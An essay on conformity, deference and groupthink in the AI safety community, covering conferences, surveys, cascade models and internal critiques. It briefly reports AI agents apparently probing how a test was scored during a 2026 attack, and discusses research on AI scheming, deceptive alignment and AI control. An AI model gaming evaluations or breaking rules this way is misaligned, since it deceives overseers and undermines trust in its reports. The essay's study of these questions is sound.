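*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported that members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. It attributed these fears to the public, futurists and science-fiction writers. One subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

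The report also encouraged some work on the danger. Panellists agreed that researchers should study how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. Horvitz and Selman did not say how many panellists disagreed with the general scepticism, or explain in detail why scientists felt so comfortable.

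In July 2009 the co-chairs and six other members presented the panel's work at IJCAI, a large international AI conference. A doctoral student in the audience who was worried about long-term AI risks would have learned that the leaders of her field thought such worries came from outsiders who needed reassurance, which could easily have kept her quiet. The panellists' view was also reasonable evidence that the danger was remote, since they knew how poorly the machines of 2009 worked.

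In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that the panel also led to a study of AI's effects on society, which he meant to continue for a century. So the panel helped make AI's long-term future a respectable subject, even though it treated the most extreme fears about that future as mistaken.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Six years later, several of the panel's members appeared at a conference alongside the people whose warnings they had doubted. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Horvitz and Selman helped to organise it, along with Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about AI, provided funding.

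The organisers of the 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), they wanted people to speak candidly. These rules let a sceptic admit to some concern without newspapers reporting it, but they also kept researchers who did not attend from finding out which of their colleagues had expressed concern.

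Participants discussed the ordinary subjects of jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI, and spent one three-hour session on the most contentious subject, whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Selman gave the talks at that session, and Yudkowsky and Vinge joined the discussion afterwards.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk, Selman recalled that the AAAI panel had seen no urgent need for action and had found the warnings from outside "too alarmist". He said that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, though he gave no figures. His main explanation was that, after more than fifty years, machines were beginning to see and hear, which let researchers connect their older planning and reasoning methods to the real world. He also mentioned faster computers, more data and heavy commercial investment.

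The change Selman described happened before the meeting, so the meeting can't have caused it. But those who had changed their minds could have learned there that others had too. He added that researchers still did not agree on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain risky experiments, but AI researchers would find it much harder to restrict techniques with many harmless uses.

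On 11 January the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) summarised its argument that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers initially signed the letter. They included Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich, both members of the 2009 panel, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

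The signatures gave outsiders information that the confidential discussions could not. But the statement was so mild that almost anyone could agree with it. A researcher who thought extinction was nonsense could sign because she wanted self-driving cars to be reliable. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the Cambridge centre's director, reassured readers in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away.

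Within days, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. That summer it awarded its first grants, to 37 projects. Computer scientists could now work on AI safety for the funding, whether or not Selman's evidence had persuaded them.

### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute held its second conference at Asilomar. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop where grant winners presented their work, followed by two and a half days of general discussion. The organisers again asked speakers' permission before publishing their talks. They also invited prominent sceptics, including Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni.

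LeCun and Etzioni took part in a panel on whether and how people would build human-level AI, and Ng in one on automation. None of them joined that afternoon's nine-person panel on what would happen if people succeeded, which included Bostrom, Musk, Russell and Tallinn. The sceptics had a chance to question whether human-level AI would be built, but the audience heard about its consequences mainly from people who took that prospect seriously.

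One of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). The speaker described a postdoc who had studied the subject in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out. The postdoc later learned that the professor had also been studying it in secret, for fear of everyone else.

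If the story is true, each of them wrongly thought the other would disapprove, and either could have ended the secrecy with a single remark. It illustrates pluralistic ignorance well, but it is third-hand and doesn't show how many other laboratories were like this one.

Alexander thought the conference helped normalize the subject partly by surrounding it with less embarrassing ones. Participants could tell their friends that they had come to hear about unemployment or biased algorithms and just happened to be there when Musk spoke about superintelligence. They then heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo, the audience applaud, and others talk about their grants.

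He concluded that the meeting had made it common knowledge that everyone valued this research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He welcomed this result even though he recognised that the agreement might not be real. An audience may applaud because it agrees, wants to be polite or admires the speaker, and people in the hall can't tell which.

The participants also produced 23 principles for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted a list from existing reports, revised it after surveying participants, and had small groups discuss it at the conference. They then surveyed everyone on each version and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

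This rule guaranteed that the final list would look like a consensus, even if no one supported the whole list. Suppose 100 people vote and a different ten reject each of the first ten principles. Each of those principles has 90 per cent support, but every voter has rejected one. The real votes were probably less scattered, but the published threshold alone can't rule this out.

People could also support a principle while disagreeing about what it implied. One principle was that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there was no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he worried much more about unemployment and terrorists. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 1,200 AI and robotics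 researchers and 2,342 other people who signed the principles, but these counts don't show reservations like his.

### Yudkowsky's question to a panel

A panel of famous researchers can also make doubt that AGI is near look better founded than it is. In his 2017 essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky described an unnamed conference where most of the panellists nodded along to the claim that AGI was very far off. Two famous panellists stayed quiet. During questions, he asked the panel for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years.

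After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than before. One suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other suggested Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In an example from Selman's Puerto Rico slides, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the reader must decide whether "it" is the ball or the table. At the time, programs were right about 50 to 60 per cent of the time, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 per cent.

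A few months later, researchers reported results of up to 70 per cent. Yudkowsky acknowledged that these results did not refute the prediction, but suspected that the panellist was now more nervous. Programs reached about 90 per cent in 2019, apparently after the two years had passed, so the panellist was narrowly right.

Yudkowsky thought the panellists had been saying what was socially desirable, to dampen hype and win applause, and began to think about actual forecasts only when he asked for one. The change in their tone gives his view some support. But his question was also harder than the one they had been discussing. People can be sure that a distant goal won't be reached soon without being able to name the easiest thing that won't be achieved by then. The panellists also risked embarrassment if they named something too easy, especially as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present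 and might have set his company to work on it.

The two panelists who stayed quiet may matter more than the two who answered. They might have disagreed with the others or had nothing to add, but either way the audience would have seen a panel in agreement.

### What authors tell reviewers

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to describe their work's broader impact, including possible harms, in a statement in the paper. This might have made concern easier to express, since an author who wrote about danger was only following instructions. But the reviewers who decided whether to accept the paper could also read the statement.

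In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) reviewed several studies of such statements at AI conferences. They found that researchers often left out the statement or wrote very little, and treated it as a formality. Those who did write one often stressed benefits and avoided serious discussion of harms. Drawing on work by Prunkl and others, Markus and colleagues suggested that authors might be anticipating how reviewers would judge them.

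An author who admits that governments could use her face-recognition method to track dissidents gives a hostile reviewer another reason to reject the paper. Her candor is also unlikely to persuade a friendly reviewer to accept a weak paper. She therefore has an incentive to mention a benefit instead, such as finding missing children.

Some researchers may write vague statements because they have nothing else to say, rather than as a strategy. Theorists often can't tell how others will eventually use a result such as a theorem about optimisation, and many computer scientists said they lacked the training to discuss ethics. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a random half of authors to write statements that reviewers would never see. If those authors described more harms, the others had been writing with reviewers in mind.

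NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Markus and colleagues' own study gives a rough idea of whether researchers began to discuss social questions more overall. They used a trained program to classify sentences in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. The share that expressed ethical or social concerns rose and fell without a clear trend.

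The share of those sentences written by teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers did rise, from 49 per cent in 2014 to 71 per cent in 2024. This is weak evidence about conference rules, because most of the papers were never subject to the NeurIPS requirement. The program also counted work on healthcare and misinformation, so the results don't show whether concern about long-horizon risks grew.

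### Workshops and position papers

Workshops are an easier way into a large conference, because their organisers choose the subject and find reviewers who care about it. Krueger recalls that the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference, in 2016, gave the subject some legitimacy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year, described the risks as engineering problems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions don't tell it to avoid doing so. A student could work on such a problem without having to discuss extinction.

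The International Conference on Machine Learning opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Authors in these tracks argue for a view instead of reporting new experiments. This helps people who write about systems that do not exist yet, since reviewers can't reject a position paper just for having no results. But if hiring committees value position papers less than ordinary ones, a young researcher may still prefer to write about something else.

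By 2026 researchers had organised a workshop on recursive self-improvement, the process behind the intelligence explosion that the AAAI panel had doubted. The workshop may reflect technical progress more than a change in social norms, since researchers now have real systems to examine. People can also attend out of a wish to build such systems rather than fear of them.

Safety researchers also hold their own conferences. In April 2026, 200 people attended the second annual conference on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their operators. At a specialised meeting like this, people can spend two days on the details instead of arguing about whether the problem is real, but they also hear less from colleagues who think it is not.

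Some of this separation is voluntary. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. Krueger had collected other reasons from researchers outside universities, who said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy.

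The number of safety papers at a conference is a poor measure of its reviewers' hostility to the subject. A conference with 20 papers on loss of control might have rejected 80 of 100 submissions, which may mean that reviewers penalise the subject, or it might have accepted 20 of only 25 because most researchers in the area chose not to submit. The publication Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, keep rediscovering existing methods because they ignore the established conferences.

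### Who gets invited

An invitation-only meeting can bring together people who would otherwise never talk, as the one in Puerto Rico did. The organisers can also keep it small enough for everyone to take part. But if a report later describes what the participants think, readers need to know how the organisers chose them.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small annual meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed the people they had invited, and 59 participants agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers. The surveys worded the question differently, but some gap is to be expected because people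 who think the danger is small rarely become leaders in preventing it.

The disputed result came from the organisers' question about where the community should put more resources. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, they wanted slightly less work on AI systems that seize power themselves, which had long been the community's main worry.

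One critic described an echo chamber in which the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and recommended reading in which prominent proponents of those ideas argued for more work on human takeovers. According to the critic, the organisers then polled the participants and presented their answers as the views of the field's "leaders and key thinkers". The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30 per cent of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

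An organiser replied that a meeting about existential risk naturally selects people who care about it. The survey was partly a response to disagreements about how the community used its resources, and participants held a wide range of views. The organiser accepted that the reading could have influenced people, but thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start, but soon ranked them by participants' votes, and some of the recommended ones ranked low. Many participants had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda.

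The organiser did not have complete data on this last point, but the summit's records could help settle it. If people who answered before the memos appeared were as keen on preventing human takeovers as those who answered afterwards, then reading the memos did not produce the result. The comparison would not show whether the choice of invitees did, since both groups were on the same invitation list.

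The wording of the question is also a problem. The critic suggested that some participants had read it as asking them to divide a fixed budget, while others had voted for more of everything. Someone who believes AI takeover is the greatest danger might still vote to spend less on it if she thinks it already receives most of the money. A slightly negative average therefore doesn't show that participants had become less afraid of it.

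A second critic cared less about the overall mix of participants than about whether the organisers had invited the strongest opponents of the prevailing view. The critic listed several groups that worry about AI but disagree with the community's central figures, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. The critic expected the summit to do moderately well by this standard. Asch's finding about a single ally gives some reason to prefer this standard, since one well-known opponent in the room may encourage more candour than several extra guests with moderate doubts.

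## Deference and agreement inside close-knit safety groups

Members of a group that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe may find it awkward to say that people exaggerate the danger. Suppose Ruth leaves her university for a safety organisation with ten staff, all of whom put the chance of a permanent loss of control this century at about 30 per cent. She still thinks it is 5 per cent. How far she should move her estimate towards theirs depends on how they came to agree.

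If all ten worked through the arguments separately and arrived at similar figures, Ruth has good reason to think she has missed something. But nine of them may have deferred to the director because the director has studied the subject for twenty years. Deferring means adopting a conclusion because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. It is often sensible, and most people defer to their doctors. But if the nine did defer, the ten figures together give Ruth no more evidence than the director's figure alone.

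Staff can also converge without a leader. In an information cascade, each newcomer sees what earlier arrivals concluded and gives that more weight than her own judgement, which adds one more person for the next newcomer to copy. In groupthink, a term popularised by the psychologist Irving Janis in 1972, members of a close group want so much to stay united that they stop looking hard at alternatives and keep any doubts to themselves. The agreement may also be the result of selection, with nobody changing their mind. The organisation may have hired people who already believed 30 per cent, while people who believed 5 per cent never applied.

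The organisation could find out which of these had happened. If its staff had written 30 per cent on their application forms, selection would explain the agreement. If they had arrived with lower figures, it could ask why they had changed their minds, and those who had deferred or copied would struggle to give an argument. Groupthink would often show up as a gap between what people said in meetings and what they wrote anonymously. No safety organisation appears to have published records like these, so most of the evidence about real groups is indirect.

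### How copying produces mistakes

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people can make mistakes by copying one another, even if none of them wants approval. Suppose a new research agenda is equally likely to be promising or worthless, and researchers decide one at a time whether to join it. Each has private evidence that is right two times in three. Each also sees earlier researchers' choices but not their evidence. If the evidence for and against joining is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

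Anna goes first and has only her own reading, so she follows it. Ben goes second. If his reading agrees with Anna's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.

Chloe then sees that Anna and Ben chose the same thing. Anna's choice is evidence of 2 to 1 in its favour. Ben's is weaker, because he may have tossed a coin. He had a 5/6 chance of matching Anna if she was right and a 2/3 chance if she was wrong, so his choice is evidence of 5 to 4. Together they make the odds 5 to 2. If Chloe's own reading points the other way, it halves the odds to 5 to 4, which still favours their choice, so she copies them whatever she has read. David therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him.

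If Ben's choice differs from Anna's, the two cancel out and Chloe starts afresh. The first two choices can therefore go three ways:

| First two choices | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 | Everyone copies the right choice |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | Everyone copies the wrong choice |
| Different | 2/9 | The next pair starts again |

Since different choices only postpone the outcome, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is 2/9 divided by 7/9, which is 2/7, or about 29 per cent. This is only slightly better than one researcher's 33 per cent error rate. A majority vote of nine researchers judging independently would be wrong only about 14 per cent of the time. With 99 researchers, the majority would be wrong well under once in a thousand votes, but a cascade would still be wrong two times in seven.

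The model assumes that everyone's evidence is equally good and independently gathered, that everyone reasons correctly and knows the others do, and that nobody cares about being liked. If people want approval, they may copy a group even when their evidence favours disagreeing with it. Voting helps only if the voters have different evidence. Nine researchers who all formed their opinion from the same book would be wrong one time in three, however they counted the votes.

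Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997 by paying students to guess which of two urns was in use. Each student privately saw one ball, which indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time, and heard the earlier guesses but not which balls the others had seen. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where they were possible.

Cascades form because people see one another's conclusions without the reasons. If Anna, Ben and the others had explained what they had read, the ninth researcher would have had nine pieces of evidence and been wrong about 14 per cent of the time, the same as the vote. She would still need to notice when people were repeating each other.

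Giving a probability instead of a yes or no also helps. After Anna says 67 per cent, Ben will say 80 if his reading agrees with hers and 50 if it doesn't, so Chloe can work out what he read. She can only do this if she knows whose opinions Ben had already taken into account. Safety researchers often publish such figures, but they rarely say whose opinions they had considered.

A cascade is easy to break because so little evidence supports it. Suppose a hundred researchers have joined the agenda, and someone then publishes a contrary finding as strong as one person's private reading. The odds in favour of joining fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next researcher whose own reading is unfavourable will stay out.

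The popularity of mechanistic interpretability could be an example. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. If he is right, this was deference more than a cascade. Two researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave more practical reasons, including that students need advisers and that there is free pizza. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work. However, people may also have been responding to the results, which were good at first but not later.

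### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Several researchers from outside the AI safety community have studied how its members come to share a view. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the group as an "epistemic community", meaning one with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

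Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group to discuss the ethics of technology. The group reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and she discovers forums where people debate the future of AI. Persuaded that she should work on the problem, she takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers posted on the same forums in her spare time. They say many people follow a similar path.

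At every step, the student meets more people who share her concern, so she could easily overestimate how much independent support it has. She may also count one argument twice if a few well-known writers persuade forecasters that AGI will arrive soon and then cite the resulting forecast. But she may still be right, and she might have reached the same view alone.

Shazeda Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that her team started the study in 2022 with the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist. They noticed that people drawn to the community had mostly studied a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics, philosophy and physics, and had read many of the same books.

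Ahmed and colleagues started with one funder's network, which probably led them to the best-connected people and made the community look more uniform than it is. They also chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth. Climate scientists and AI ethicists have favourite books and conferences too, so without a comparison nobody can say that safety researchers are unusually closed. The study describes how members could come to agree but does not measure how often they do.

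The critics may also have a shared outlook, though that wouldn't make the paper's description wrong. The paper appeared in a special issue whose editors argued that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. On Overthink, Ahmed called the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and said that institutions had fallen for hype. A contributor who thought the extinction risk was serious might have felt as out of place in that issue as a doubter does in a safety group.

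The publication Transformer reports that some safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date and socialise almost entirely with one another. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, admits members who have earned the trust of existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

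Hiring through friends is an ordinary way to save time, and members of a small field naturally know one another. But someone who doubts the danger has fewer friends in the field to recommend her, so the practice can make a group more uniform even if nobody asks what she believes. The publication Transformer has criticized the community, and its criticism is more credible because it receives most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy with ties to effective altruism.

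### Safety and ethics researchers

People who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, could challenge the safety community's assumptions if the two groups worked together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often the groups collaborate. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

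Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 1,233 worked only on safety, 1,003 only on ethics and 2,328 on both. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. If the specialists had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

The headline figure of 83.1 per cent probably describes only specialists, leaving out the 51 per cent of authors who worked on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with their own side, as were 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers'. For every 100 collaborations between the two sides, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 are 83.1 per cent of the 591 collaborations among specialists, which matches the headline figure without including anyone who worked on both. However, some authors may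 be counted as working on both only because they used a keyword such as "misinformation" in passing.

Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship links separating pairs of researchers. Within five links, they could connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics specialist, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the labels at random. But they could connect only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics specialists within the same distance, so ethics specialists were slightly closer to safety specialists than to each other. Within seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and same-field pairs was small enough to be due to chance.

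They also warn that communication between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two sides. With random labels, the share was still 52.9 per cent, so the concentration mostly reflects a few authors having very many collaborators.

The study shows a separation among specialists, but it doesn't show that social pressure caused it, since people usually write papers with others who have the same training. The "safety" papers include ordinary work on making models robust, much of it presumably by people with no connection to effective altruism. The study also leaves out forum posts and unreviewed papers, where close-knit safety groups publish much of their work.

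Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 conference papers in *Whose Safety?* and found that safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category and defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups. The growth in safety papers is good news for anyone worried about groupthink, because safety researchers who publish at large general conferences have to satisfy reviewers from outside their community.

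### Looking for scheming

A group that expects a danger may also be too quick to see it in experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers grew attached to the animals and reported remarkable conversations. In 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

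*Lessons from a Chimp* warns of a similar bias in research on AI scheming. It argues that most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community that already expected very powerful AI soon. It recommends that researchers rely less on anecdotes, include control conditions and avoid describing AI systems as if they had human thoughts. It doesn't dismiss the possibility of scheming or existential risk.

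People who believe in a danger are the most likely to look for it, so the authors' shared beliefs don't show that their results are wrong. A fairer test would give believers and sceptics the same records of what AI systems did, without revealing which came from control conditions. If the believers reported scheming in the control records too, their expectations would be influencing what they saw.

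Outside checks on alignment research may be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The standard is also harsh, since a paper announcing a new result can hardly cite a replication of it. Nine of the ten papers seriously discussed their own limitations, which would be unexpected in a group that suppresses doubt.

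### Criticism from inside

Some of the sharpest accounts of conformity come from people who have worked on existential risk. In 2020 the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer criticised effective altruists for seeking "value-aligned" colleagues. She thought the phrase had come to mean people who accepted the movement's usual beliefs, methods and priorities, rather than simply people who want to do as much good as they can. She also worried that members deferred to leaders though nobody had verified that their judgement was better.

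Safety organisations have a good reason to want colleagues who share their aims. They could train a talented engineer who doesn't care about the danger, and she could then leave to build more powerful models. Effective altruists discussing a start-up that might speed up dangerous AI, in *casebash's Shortform*, agreed that they should be careful about whom they empower. But an organisation can ask applicants whether they want to prevent a catastrophe without asking how likely they think one is. If it rejects those who say 5 per cent, it loses the people most likely to notice if its own estimate of 30 per cent is too high.

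In December 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, published "Democratising Risk". They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. In this view, extinction is especially terrible because it would prevent an enormous future population from enjoying the benefits of advanced technology. They objected that most people don't hold this view, and that a small group shouldn't use it to define and manage humanity's risks.

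Cremer said that many colleagues had responded constructively to the drafts, but that some had insisted the field welcomed criticism and then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend funders. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

Her account gives one side of a dispute with unnamed reviewers, who may have thought the paper was poor. She observed that the more a reviewer identified with effective altruism, the worse the reaction. Loyalty could explain this, but the same people knew the criticised work best and may have spotted more mistakes. The reported fear about funders is harder to explain by the paper's quality, since a bad paper does not usually threaten a field's funding.

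FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer recalled saying on a podcast six months before the collapse that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She had described the kind of trust that made it hard for members to question Bankman-Fried, though she had not predicted the fraud.

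In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a critique of the movement that ran to more than 20,000 words. They said they withheld their names because they feared for their careers, funding and access to the community. They argued that members welcome "shallow" criticism, such as a technical correction in the movement's vocabulary, but resist "deep" criticism, which attacks its basic assumptions or its prominent figures.

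The critics gave an example from a contest in which the movement offered prizes for criticism of itself. One pseudonymous entry, which won nothing, warned about conflicts of interest and the dangers of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Readers voted down a related comment that gave reasons to be wary of him, and its author eventually deleted it. This happened before the collapse, when the warning could have been useful. However, the critics chose the example after they knew about the collapse, and the forum must also have ignored many warnings that proved mistaken.

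They also said that each of them had arrived at most of the criticisms independently, and learned only later, in private conversations, that others shared them. This resembles the pluralistic ignorance that AE Studio's surveys suggest, in which effective altruists overestimated their community's enthusiasm for work on AI risk. Ten volunteers can't show how many others agreed with them. The critique was discussed at length on the movement's public forum, but people who had already left because of their deep criticisms would not have taken part.

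Some of the silence after the collapse came from concern about harm to organisations. In *RobBensinger's Shortform*, Bensinger published an exchange from December 2022 in which an anonymous person said that everyone was reluctant to say anything in public because the risk was so high, and later explained that this meant the risk to organisations. Managers who keep quiet during a fraud investigation may understand what went wrong, so their silence isn't evidence of groupthink.

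### How groups drift to extremes

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers and the main meeting place of the rationalists, a movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason better. In *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, Habryka (2023) tried to explain why a few groups around the community had become reckless or abusive. His three main cases were FTX, Leverage Research, and a small circle around Jack LaSota. Prosecutors have since charged some members of that circle with murder.

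His explanation is that group members compete to show the most devotion, for example by working longer hours or accepting stranger conclusions. The least devoted become uncomfortable and leave, which raises the average level of devotion, and the competition continues from that higher level. Rationalists call the departures "evaporative cooling", by analogy with a liquid that cools when its most energetic molecules escape.

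When members leave, a group's average view can shift a lot without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 per cent, an average of 27.5. If the two lowest leave because they feel out of place, the average rises to 32.5. If the members at 15 and 20 per cent, now the most doubtful, leave too, it rises to 37.5. Someone like the effective altruist who wrote on the movement's forum that its focus on AGI had left them disappointed and alienated might be among the first to leave.

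Habryka gave his explanation at most a 50 per cent chance of accounting for the cases. One reader thought he had it backwards and that people who mainly want to fit in may be the sanest members of a group, since many people go to church for the company and never act on the odder doctrines. On this view, the dangerous members are those who sincerely believe the group's ideas and act on them without the usual restraint. A group that scared off its casual members would then be at risk even if nobody competed to seem devoted.

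Closeness alone does not make a group abusive. Leverage consisted of many small research groups, and Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that some stayed basically normal while others fell into cycles of abuse. Former members did not blame any single person. Asterisk also found that most people in dysfunctional rationalist groups were in precarious positions, with some mentally ill, unemployed, or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep. A member who has doubts but depends on the group for housing can't easily leave, so she is under more pressure to conform.

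These cases are extreme. Most safety researchers have ordinary jobs and homes, so the cases are weak evidence about whether the typical researcher overestimates the danger. They do suggest that a member with friends, savings and career prospects outside the group can disagree more easily.

### The case for a close community

The community's defenders reply that its unpopular ideas would not have survived without it. David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded concern about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A researcher who met that reaction every day needed colleagues who would discuss the details without asking her to justify the whole subject again.

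But a supportive group will protect a bad idea as well as a good one. Most physicists rejected cold fusion within months of its announcement in 1989, yet a small community of believers has held conferences on it ever since. Safety researchers formed a close community because they needed support, but Ruth can't tell from that whether to trust their figure of 30 per cent.

The second reply is that members disagree openly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common fear was that AI systems would seize control, but some experts questioned the assumptions behind this story, and others worried more about inequality, instability or a gradual loss of human influence. When asked about the community's mistakes, they mentioned insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments and a lack of independent thought. The interviewer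 had asked them to give their own view instead of deferring to others, so they may have sounded more independent than they are when they choose what to work on.

The community has also paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", one of the winners, contradicts one of the community's central fears. It is hard to call this criticism shallow, since it implies that many members are working on the wrong problem, though the anonymous critics could answer that it used the movement's own vocabulary and methods.

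In 2025 a pseudonymous critic published a long attack on the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems soon surpass people. The critic posted it on the forums where the scenario had its keenest readers. The forecasters acknowledged some errors and revised the model. A group prone to groupthink would have been more likely to ignore the critic or question the critic's loyalty.

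Defenders also point out that some of the community's predictions came true. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story on LessWrong about how AI might develop up to 2026. He foresaw $100 million training runs and export restrictions on AI chips. He also expected propaganda and censorship to have split the internet into hostile territories by now, which looks much less accurate. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents seem to have been trying to find out how a test was scored, fits older warnings that AI systems might break rules in pursuit of narrow goals.

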